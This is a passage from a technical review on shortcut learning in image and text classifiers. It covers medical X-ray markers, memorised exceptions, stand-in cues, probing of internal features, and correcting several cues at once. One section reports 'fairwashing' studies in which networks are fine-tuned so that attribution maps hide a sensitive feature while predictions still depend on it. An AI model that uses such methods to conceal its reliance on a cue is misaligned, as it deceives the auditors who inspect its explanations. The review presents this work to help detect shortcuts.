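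These gains are evidence of transfer, but they are small, and SPIRE removed only part of the problem. The difference in racket detection between pictures with and without people, averaged over detection thresholds, shrank by 31%.

SPIRE had a much larger effect on a classifier that relied on aeroplanes to distinguish runways from streets. It raised the classifier's average precision from 48.9 to 83.2 on COCO images with the cue balanced. Plumb and colleagues did not test that classifier on another dataset.

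These scores come from unedited photographs. A network retrained on images edited with grey boxes can learn to handle the boxes, so a cue-swap test that uses the same edits is too easy. Photographs that never contained a person are a better test of whether the network can recognise a racket alone.

### Medical images and other hospitals

In a medical benchmark, Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. Sex and diagnosis followed the same pairing in 95% of the training images. They tested the networks on the original test set, on a balanced subset and on a subset where 95% of images had the reverse pairing. The table gives AUC as a percentage, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

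| Training | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 79 | 46 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| Features split, distance correlation penalised | 79 | 79 | 49 |
| Both of these together | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| Features split, mutual information penalised | 88 | 88 | 85 |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure how much the features for the disease depend on the features for sex. The ordinary network scored 79 on the balanced test, which gave little indication that it would score below chance on the reversed one. Repeating the rare combinations during training was enough to recover nearly all of the lost performance.

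The networks with similar AUCs, of 84 or 85, still differed in how much information they kept about the cue, the patient's sex. Müller and Berens tried to predict sex from the features meant for the disease. Accuracy of 50% would mean that the features held no information about sex. They got 85% for the ordinary network, 67% after repeating rare combinations, and 54% when they also penalised distance correlation.

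This benchmark resembles the problem of correcting a medical model, but it doesn't test transfer between hospitals. The training and test images come from the same dataset, and the researchers trained each network from scratch with a sex label for every image. Delzer and Bender's training and test tissue slides also come from the same two hospitals.

Images from an outside hospital may contain the same shortcut cue as the training data, as DeGrave and colleagues pointed out, so they don't automatically provide a fair test. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, an established chest X-ray network, on images from other sources. CheXNet detected collapsed lungs poorly in patients without a chest drain, and its performance improved notably as the share of patients with drains rose.

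A network's overall detection rate at a new hospital can depend on how many patients with collapsed lungs have already been treated with a chest drain. Suppose a network detects 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% without. It will find 84% of cases at a hospital where 80% of these patients have drains, and 66% where only 20% do. To tell whether a correction reduced the network's reliance on drains, the hospital needs separate results for patients with and without them.

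A hospital could also check whether the network's evidence comes from the chest. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a measure that allows for differences in how hospitals frame the image:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies.

If the chest fills half of the picture and receives 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. A network that spread its attribution evenly would score 1. The measure can be computed without cue labels, but it would not detect reliance on a drain, because the drain lies inside the chest.

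Some developers of clinical software have used marks drawn on the images to reduce errors caused by chest drains. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, added such annotations to the training of a program that detects collapsed lungs, to improve accuracy and reduce bias. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* reports that training a program partly on manually annotated X-rays of patients lying on their backs helped to reduce how often it mistook drains for collapsed lungs.

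This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the marks at an outside hospital. That would require retraining the same program twice, once with the clinicians' marks and once without, then testing both versions at a hospital that supplied no training data and reporting results separately for each combination of drain and diagnosis. None of the experiments by Delzer and Bender, Plumb and colleagues, or Müller and Berens meets these conditions, so there is still little direct evidence that clinicians' corrections carry over to other hospitals.

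## How a model can fit the corrections and keep the shortcut

A corrected X-ray classifier can correctly diagnose every case the radiologist marked and still use the hospital marker to diagnose everyone else. It may have memorised the marked cases, or its attribution maps may have changed while its diagnoses did not. It may have switched to an unmarked feature that carries the same information. Or it may have stopped using the marker but still encode it in its internal features, so later training can bring the shortcut back.

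### Memorising the exceptions

In the simplified dataset, the marker rule gets 20 of the 1,000 training images wrong. A large network can fit all 1,000 by keeping that rule and memorising the 20 exceptions, for example from random detail in their pixels. A lung rule that is right 90% of the time gets 100 images wrong, so a network using it would have to memorise five times as many exceptions.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that large models tend towards the solution that needs less memorising. They analysed a linear model with one core feature, one cue and a large number of noise features, which let the model fit a single example without affecting the others. Training such a model favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. They proved that this sum is

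- at most a + b × (number of minority examples) for the best model that uses the cue and not the core feature
- at least c × (number of training examples) for any model that uses the core feature and not the cue,

where a, b and c don't depend on the number of examples. If the minority groups are small enough and the core feature is noisier than the cue, using the cue and memorising the exceptions is the cheaper solution. Under the conditions of their theorem, the large model then gets at least two-thirds of new examples in its worst group wrong. A model without the noise features gets less than a quarter wrong.

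Their experiments on real images followed the same pattern. They gave every group equal total weight in training and varied the model's size.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, best large model | 0% | 42.4% |

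The large models scored perfectly on the minority groups in training but did worst on new members of those groups. Their average test error was lower than the small models'. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a related model, that relying on a cue can improve performance on test data from the same source as the training data.

Giving the exceptions more weight often does little once a model has memorised them, as with full-length Group DRO training. Discarding majority images works better because it changes how many images the model must memorise under each rule. In a balanced subset of 40 images from the simplified dataset, the marker rule misclassifies 20 and the lung rule about four. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data, and its worst-group test error was 15.1%.

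A perfect score on the cases an expert marked is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked. The same is true of a perfect score on the balanced sets that most of Delzer and Bender's networks had already memorised.

### How many unseen cases a test needs

The way to detect memorising is to test the classifier on minority examples from patients who were not in its training data. Small tests are unreliable even when the score is perfect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

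p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 correct | 78% |
| 8 out of 8 correct | 31% |
| 29 out of 29 correct | 10% |
| 59 out of 59 correct | 5% |

A classifier that gets eight out of eight unseen cases right could still be wrong on almost a third of such patients.

Measuring an accuracy that isn't close to 100% takes more cases. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. It is largest when p is 50%, where a margin of ten percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 cases. If the developer can safely assume an accuracy near 90%, about 35 are enough.

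These numbers apply to each minority group separately. Pneumonia patients without a marker make up 1% of the simplified dataset, so finding 96 of them at random would require checking about 9,600 images. Searching only patients with pneumonia would reduce this to 4,800, and software that detects the marker could do most of the searching.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

An attribution penalty can lower the score that a map gives to the cue without making the model use the cue any less.

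Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, exploited this on purpose. They took trained networks that made predictions about people, and fine-tuned them to make a sensitive feature such as gender look unimportant. Their loss was

L′ = L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|,

where L is the prediction loss, n is the number of people, xᵢⱼ is the value of the sensitive feature j for person i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This is very similar to the input-gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed for corrections. A developer trying to remove a shortcut and one trying to conceal it could therefore run almost the same training.

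On an income dataset, the penalty lowered gender's average importance rank by six to eight places, according to six attribution methods. Test accuracy fell by about 2.7 percentage points. But plots of the networks' average output for each value of a sensitive feature showed that the output could still change considerably with that feature. The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate than networks trained with the feature held constant, which suggests that they still used information from it.

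A model can fit the corrections and still rely on gender because gender has only two values in the data, so a gradient penalty can miss its effect. The same can happen with a pixel that is always black or white.

The experiment does not prove that a gradient penalty always leaves the shortcut in place. In the income data, the fine-tuned networks changed their predictions for about 10% of people, and the penalty made the networks less fair for some features and fairer for others. A similar penalty did remove the shortcut on the digits with grey squares, so a low attribution score can occur whether the shortcut remains or has been removed.

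Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why there is so much room for this. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Training determines how a model behaves on realistic images, but does little to determine how its output would change if an image became unrealistic. Many attribution methods are sensitive mainly to those unrealistic changes.

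They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which equal 0.4 × income for everyone. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing anyone's score:

score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

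The weights now make gender look negligible, but the bank treats every applicant exactly as before. Anders and colleagues similarly trained copies of image classifiers that gave nearly the same outputs as the originals but had attribution maps in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

A cue-swap test exposes the bank's shortcut. Changing an applicant's gender and nothing else moves the score by 1.8 under both formulas.

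A second attribution method is a useful but weaker check. LIME still highlighted the grey squares after a penalty had reduced their input-gradient score to zero, but Dimanov's single penalty lowered the sensitive feature's rank under all six methods, including LIME. Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of a map that corresponds to unrealistic changes. In the bank example, the corrected maps are identical for both formulas. Estimating which changes are realistic is difficult, and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a collection of small photographs.

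Other measures of whether a model uses the right evidence have a similar weakness. Ying and colleagues tested several on models that answer questions about pictures, including whether the answers stay the same when irrelevant parts of the picture change. None predicted a model's accuracy on questions from a shifted distribution better than its accuracy on ordinary questions did alone.

### Moving to a stand-in

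A classifier can stop using the marker and still identify the hospital from another feature. Suppose the hospital that uses the marker also prints a strip of text along the edge of its X-rays. In 99% of images, the strip and the marker are either both present or both absent, and the exceptions are random.

Adding the text to the earlier two-feature model of lungs and marker gives the score

s = w_L x_L + w_M x_M + w_T x_T,

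where x_T is +1 if the strip is present and −1 if it isn't. The radiologist has circled only the marker, so training minimises

average of (y − s)² + λ w_M².

| λ | Lung weight | Marker weight | Text weight | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on pneumonia without a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 98% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 97% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 97% | 1% |
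| 10 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 97% | 1% |

Before the correction, the text has no weight because it adds no information beyond the marker. An attribution map would not highlight it, so the radiologist would have no reason to circle it. As the penalty rises, almost all of the marker's weight shifts to the text. Without the text, a λ of 1 was enough to make the model base every diagnosis on the lungs.

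A cue-swap test on the marker would miss this. At λ = 10, adding or removing the marker hardly changes the score, so the correction appears to have worked. Unedited, marker-free X-rays of pneumonia patients reveal the problem because they usually lack the text too. A developer should therefore test on both edited images and naturally occurring exceptions.

The developer can vary more of the image at a time to find out what has replaced the marker. In separate tests, they might move the marker to another corner or change its shape, remove the text, or replace everything outside the chest with the border of an X-ray from a different hospital. If only replacing the border changes the diagnosis, the stand-in is probably somewhere in the border. Even that test would miss some stand-ins, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

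A stand-in can be a property of the whole image rather than an object in it. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been imaged from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. A network scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pairing and about 40% when the pairing was reversed. Front-to-back images make the heart look larger, which probably accounts for some of the drop. But if two hospitals took these views in different proportions, a classifier could use the view in place of the marker, and an expert would have no specific region to circle.

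Data about people also often contain features that can stand in for others. Dimanov and colleagues note that a network could infer someone's gender from whether a record lists them as a husband or a wife.

The linear example understates how well corrections generalise in one respect, because it gives every feature its own weight. In an image network, penalising one marker may also weaken the response to similar-looking marks elsewhere, as probably happened with the half-masked grey squares. This effect is less likely to help with a strip of text or a different camera angle.

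Correcting one cue can also strengthen a separate shortcut. Alavi (2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*) proves in a simplified linear model that this can leave individual groups worse off.

### Keeping the cue in the internal features

Some corrections change how a model uses its internal features but leave the shortcut cue in them. Last-layer retraining leaves the features unchanged by design, so the cue remains exactly as easy to detect in them.

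Researchers test whether a model encodes the cue by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the cue from the model's internal features. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) applied this idea to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Earlier researchers had found a gender direction in these embeddings, roughly the difference between "he" and "she", and had developed two ways to remove gender bias. One method set each gender-neutral word's component along that direction to zero. The other trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in a single number, which users could drop.

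Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embeddings. They trained a probe on 1,000 of them and tested whether it could predict the association of the other 4,000.

| Method | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Set the gender direction to zero | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Train with gender in one number | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Information about gender survived because words with similar associations stayed close to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Projective ClArC also removes a single direction, so it could leave similar traces of a marker in an image network.

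Training a language model against a cue can even make that cue easier to detect. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The methods they tested first train a weak model that tends to rely on cues. One method then multiplies each example's loss in the main model by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. Examples whose correct label the cue predicts therefore count for less, and a larger γ reduces their weight further.

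The probe had to detect whether every word in the second sentence also appeared in the first. Mendelson and Belinkov measured *compression*, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without the probe divided by the number needed with it. A higher value means the cue is easier to extract.

| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy where the word-overlap rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 1.9 | – |
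| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Weak model given hand-chosen cues | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Weak model is a small language model | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Word overlap was easiest to extract from the internal representations of the models that relied on it least. Raising γ also made it easier to extract. On a second dataset, however, two of the methods improved accuracy without making overlap easier to extract. For negation words on the original dataset, the correlation between robustness and extractability was slightly negative.

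A model may not use a cue that a probe can recover. In a linear model with a weight of 0.8 on the lungs and zero on the marker, a probe can read the marker perfectly from the inputs, but changing the marker never affects the diagnosis. A language model may benefit from detecting word overlap, since it could then pay closer attention to word order in those sentences. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that making a cue easier to extract isn't necessarily bad. A cue-swap test is the right way to find out whether the model uses the cue now.

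The information matters more if someone retrains the model. A hospital might fine-tune a corrected classifier on its own X-rays, where the marker again appears with pneumonia. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) tested a similar situation by freezing the internal features of debiased language models and retraining only the classification layer on biased data. Gender bias returned in all the models, and compression predicted how much of it returned.

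A developer could also measure how quickly the corrected classifier relearns the shortcut, by fine-tuning it on images with the original pairing and running a cue-swap test after every few batches. The developer would need to compare the results with those of a similar network that never had the shortcut, because any network may learn to use the marker if it predicts the label in the training data. If the corrected classifier returns to the marker after 50 images and the comparison network needs 5,000, the correction has mostly stopped the classifier from using the shortcut without removing the learned features that support it. If they take about equally long, little remains of the old shortcut that makes relearning easier.

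Some newer methods reduce the shortcut information in a model's representations. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports that its training method leaves less of this information than earlier methods do and improves accuracy on minority examples.

### Checking a text classifier

Text is easier to edit than X-rays, so software can now run some of these checks automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a procedure with four steps before any retraining:

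1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads unlabelled training examples and writes possible cues as short programs. One might return "true" if the second sentence contains a negation word.
2. **Filter them.** The software keeps cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. **Compare errors.** For a cue associated with "contradiction", the software takes examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It counts how often the classifier answers "contradiction" anyway, and compares this with a control group of examples without the cue.
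4. **Edit examples.** One language model rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and another checks the result. The cue passes if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The last step is needed because examples with a cue can differ from the control group in other ways. On the sentence task, the software narrowed 625 candidates to ten. All ten passed the error comparison for both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. The edits confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. Removing shared words had the biggest effect, lowering the average probability of "follows from" by 15 points.

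Failing the last step does not prove that a model ignores a cue. The cue that failed for both models was "always" or "every" in the first sentence paired with "never" or "no" in the second. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation words did (7.9 points). But the test had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples for that cue, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with the models not using the cue, but they calculate that the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

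This procedure compares errors on training examples, which a corrected model will get right if it has memorised the exceptions. Running the comparison on unseen examples would avoid this problem. The developer could also apply the same edits before and after the correction to see how much each cue's effect has shrunk.

The edits are fairly reliable, since 94 of the 100 checked preserved the correct label. However, they often remove several cues at once, so the measured effect can overstate the influence of any one cue. The procedure also finds only cues that a short program can detect. It would miss a shortcut based on writing style or topic, and a corrected model could still start relying on one of those.

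## What happens to shortcuts nobody labelled

Correcting one shortcut can make a classifier worse on images where a different cue misleads it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on several datasets, and a theory from 2026 explains when to expect it.

### Two cues in pictures of cars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car, a background and an object beside the car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object are both cues, because a city car usually appears in a place like an alley, next to an object like a stop sign, while a country car might appear on a forest road next to a cow.

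The two cues, background and object, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images and vary independently. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

The researchers corrected networks using labels for one cue or for both. The table gives test accuracy, calculated from the drops they reported. The "usual mix" column weights the groups by their share of the training data.

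| Correction | Cue labels | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
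| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels alone, Group DRO raised accuracy by about nine points on images where only the background misleads, but lowered it by about 17 points on images where only the object misleads. Object labels alone had the opposite effect. Last-layer retraining produced the same pattern with smaller changes. Accuracy in the worst group, where both cues mislead, rose every time, so a developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have missed these drops.

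Guessing the cue labels automatically did not solve the problem. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. After one initial pass through the data, the network relied mainly on the background, so the method corrected that shortcut and made the other one worse. After two passes, it relied about equally on both cues, and the method made the background shortcut worse and corrected the other. Accuracy where only the background was misleading was 87.8% with one initial pass and 71.3% with two.

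The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. It also raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and by 36 points after a correction aimed at texture or background. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

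### Why correcting one cue can hurt a group

Alavi explains the pattern with a linear model in which the features vary independently once the label is fixed. With unlimited training data, a feature's influence depends only on u, the share of images in which it agrees with the label:

strength = log(u / (1 − u)).

A feature that agrees with the label half the time has a strength of zero. A correction randomises a cue in every training image, which reduces that cue's strength to zero and leaves the other strengths unchanged. The classifier gets a group right if the features pointing to the correct label have a greater total strength than those pointing to the wrong one.

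Suppose the lungs indicate the correct diagnosis in 90% of X-rays (a strength of 2.20), the hospital marker in 95% (2.94) and heart-monitor wires in 80% (1.39). The table shows the score for each group of patients whose lungs indicate the correct diagnosis. A positive score means a correct answer.

| Misleading cue | No correction | Wires corrected | Marker corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
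| Neither | +6.53 | +5.14 | +3.58 | +2.20 |
| Wires only | +3.76 | +5.14 | +0.81 | +2.20 |
| Marker only | +0.64 | −0.75 | +3.58 | +2.20 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | +0.81 | +2.20 |

The uncorrected classifier works like a majority vote, because any two features outweigh the third. If a patient with pneumonia has wires but no marker, the lungs and wires together outweigh the missing marker. If the radiologist labels the wires but doesn't notice the marker, the correction removes the wires' influence. The missing marker then outweighs the lungs, and this patient's diagnosis changes from right to wrong. The worst group's score still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75, but its patients continue to get the wrong diagnosis.

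Correcting only the marker is enough for the model to get every group right. In general, the lowest score is the core feature's strength minus the total strength of the uncorrected cues. This score rises with each correction, and once it is above zero the model gets every group right. A developer therefore doesn't have to correct every cue, and should start with the strongest. But weak cues add up, and three uncorrected cues that each agree with the diagnosis only 70% of the time have a combined strength of 2.54, enough to outweigh the lungs.

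The uncorrected classifier would again look best in ordinary validation, because it is right 96.7% of the time on new patients from the same hospitals. Accuracy is 95% after correcting for the wires and 90% after correcting for the marker.

The same arithmetic helps explain the UrbanCars results. The two cues, background and object, are equally strong, so when only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out and the model's answer depends on the car. Correcting the model's reliance on the background removes this effect, so a misleading object can then affect the answer.

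In this model, the uncorrected marker does more harm even though its weight does not increase. A near-copy of a marked cue, by contrast, takes over the weight that the marked cue loses. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once, suggests that a weak cue can likewise make a model rely less on a strong one, but says the effects of such interactions are still unknown.

### Tests with two, four and eight cues

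Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with two cues, the background, which matched the bird in 95% of training images, and a watermark, which matched in 90%. Correcting only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. Correcting only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background misleads. These losses were much smaller than the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after correcting only the background, 85.8% after correcting only the watermark, and 98.2% after correcting both.

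They were much larger in a harder test. Small networks learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted cues, such as coloured patches and a border. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi corrected four of the cues with exact edits and left the other four alone.

| Network | Usual mix | Only the first four cues mislead | Only the other four mislead | Worst group |
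|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 99.9% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| First four cues corrected | 99.2% | 100.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| All eight corrected | 72.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 68.6% |

Each of the middle columns averages over 15 groups in which one or more of the four cues mislead. Correcting the first four cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points when only uncorrected cues misled. Eleven of those 15 groups got significantly worse and none improved. In the remaining four groups, only one cue misled, and the other three uncorrected cues outweighed it.

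A developer who tested only the corrected cues would have seen a perfect score. The network with four cues corrected reached that score by relying on the four uncorrected ones, which all agreed with the label in those images. The network with all eight cues corrected scores worst on the usual mix, but it is the only one of the three that can reliably tell a cat from a dog when the cues mislead.

Having many cues also makes each one harder to detect. Randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of the uncorrected network's predictions, because the other seven still determined the answer. A cue-swap test that recorded only changed predictions found no cues in three of five networks, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight in every network.

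How well last-layer retraining worked again depended on what the network had already learned. On Waterbirds, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In an experiment with four planted cues and a network trained from scratch, retraining the last layer reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

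The four-cue experiment also contradicted the theory's prediction that a group should be unaffected by further corrections once all its misleading cues have been corrected. Such groups lost 8.5 points on average when Alavi corrected another cue. The network often misjudged the animal itself, and the cues that still agreed with the label had been compensating for those mistakes.

### Accuracy lost when a cue is removed

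In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) proved that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the label perfectly.

Suppose the correct output is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the cue equals z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it doesn't show how the output depends on z₂. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, the model learns 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With the cue, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on the cue, which amounts to 2z₁ + αz₂. The cue therefore makes the model correct on every example if α is 2, but makes its predictions worse whenever z₂ is not zero if α is −2.

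Removing a cue can therefore help some groups and hurt others. Khani and Liang tested this on celebrity portraits, where the task was to detect lipstick and the cue was earrings. The network received the photograph and a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings. They removed the cue by dropping that input, although the earrings could still be visible in the photograph.

| People in the photographs | Share | With the cue | Without the cue | Without the cue, after self-training |
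|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

The overall loss was one point, but there was a gain of 26 points for people who wore only earrings and a loss of 11 for people who wore both. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the loss shrank as the training set grew, which is consistent with the theory.

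The last column shows a partial remedy that needs no extra human labels. The network with the cue is used to label 50,000 new photographs, and a second network without the cue learns from those labels. This recovered most of the overall loss and kept the gain for people who wore only earrings.

Removing one cue can also increase the weight on another. Suppose a core feature and two cues all equal 1 in the only training example, and the correct output is 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each of the three a weight of 2/3. Without the second cue, the core feature and the first cue each get a weight of 1.

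Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind in the portraits. When they removed hair colour as a second cue, accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The network that used hair colour was also slightly less sensitive to changes in the earrings input. Removing one cue can therefore make an unmarked cue more harmful, either because the removed cue no longer counteracts it or because the model gives it more weight.

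### Finding the unmarked cues

Software can suggest cues that an expert has missed, but it can't determine from the training data alone which features are core. Alavi illustrates this with two features that both predict the label. The data can be read with the first as core and the second as a cue, or the other way round. On images where the features disagree, any classifier's accuracies under the two readings add up to 100%, so a classifier that is right on 90% of these images under one reading is right on 10% under the other.

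Alavi's method, PEEL, tests possible cues by editing them and measuring how much the model's score changes. One version finds candidate cues by comparing images that the model got wrong, or nearly got wrong, with those it classified most confidently. Other AI models describe the differences, discard those that concern the object itself and turn the rest into edits. PEEL then retrains the model on the edits that change its score more than harmless edits do.

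The method correctly identified the background and watermark as shortcuts on Waterbirds, and the background and object on UrbanCars. But correcting them depended heavily on the quality of the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the exact-edits column, the edits came from a list made for each dataset, so the software had to choose the right ones but not create them.

| Dataset | No correction | Exact edits | Generated edits |
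|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |

The generated edits rarely damaged the bird or car, but they often failed to change the cue. In the first round of tests, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

The method was less useful for text. Alavi tried it on BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using software to rewrite the training examples. The method mostly found differences in style and missed the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues had documented. On the half of their test where that rule fails, BERT scored 20.0% without a correction and 26.9% with rewrites chosen from its mistakes. Using 12 standard kinds of rewrite equally, without searching for the important ones,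 raised the score to 31.7%. A correction designed around the word-overlap rule raised it to 58.5%, so knowing the shortcut in advance helped far more than searching for it.

### When a verdict on an edit is wrong

If a reviewer approves an edit that removes the hospital marker but also clears the infection from the lungs, the training data will contain healthy-looking lungs labelled "pneumonia". This weakens the link between the lungs' appearance and the diagnosis.

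Alavi calculates how many such mistakes a correction can tolerate. If p is the share of images in which the core feature agrees with the label, and a share δ of the approved edits have reversed it, the agreement falls to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. All groups stay right as long as

δ < (p − s(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the total strength of the uncorrected cues and s(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) converts that strength back into a share.

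In the X-ray example, p is 0.90. If the developer corrects the marker and leaves the wires, s(R) is 0.80 and the limit is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. At that error rate, the lungs match the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, the same as the wires. If the developer corrects both cues, s(R) is 0.50 and the limit is 50%. If the marker remains, no error rate is low enough, because the marker outweighs the lungs even when every verdict is correct.

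These limits assume equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. When pneumonia is rarer, the classifier starts with a bias towards "healthy", which acts like another uncorrected cue. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, the limit with both cues corrected falls from 50% to 12.5%. With the wires uncorrected, the classifier misdiagnoses some pneumonia patients even if every verdict is right.

In the Waterbirds experiment, with only the background corrected, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had the wrong bird. The original formula gave a limit of 10%. Alavi added the adjustment for unequal classes after seeing this result, which lowered the limit to 3%. The adjusted formula fits the data better, but this experiment isn't an independent test of it. In the networks with four planted cues, accuracy declined gradually as errors increased, with no sharp limit.

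A single bad edit can make a linear model ignore the core feature completely if the core feature and the uncorrected cues agree with the label in every original training image. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy dropped to zero as soon as the model fitted the badly edited example. Penalising large weights prevented this.

### Auditing the verdicts

To catch bad edits, PEEL audits 50 approved edits of each type and calculates the highest plausible error rate for that type. If all 50 are good, this upper limit is 5.8%. PEEL discards the type if the limit exceeds 15%, which happens when four or more of the 50 edits are bad.

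To test the audit, Alavi included a type of edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the original label. All 50 sampled edits of this type failed the audit, so the type was rejected. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy would have been 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

An audit also makes it possible to put an upper limit on the corrected model's error rate on edited images:

error ≤ e + m₁ + (c + m₂) / (1 − d).

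Here e is the measured error rate on ordinary images, c is the share of approved edits that change the model's prediction, and d is the highest rate of bad edits that is plausible given the audit. The margins m₁ and m₂ allow for chance and shrink as the samples grow. If there are several types of edit, the last term uses the type with the largest value.

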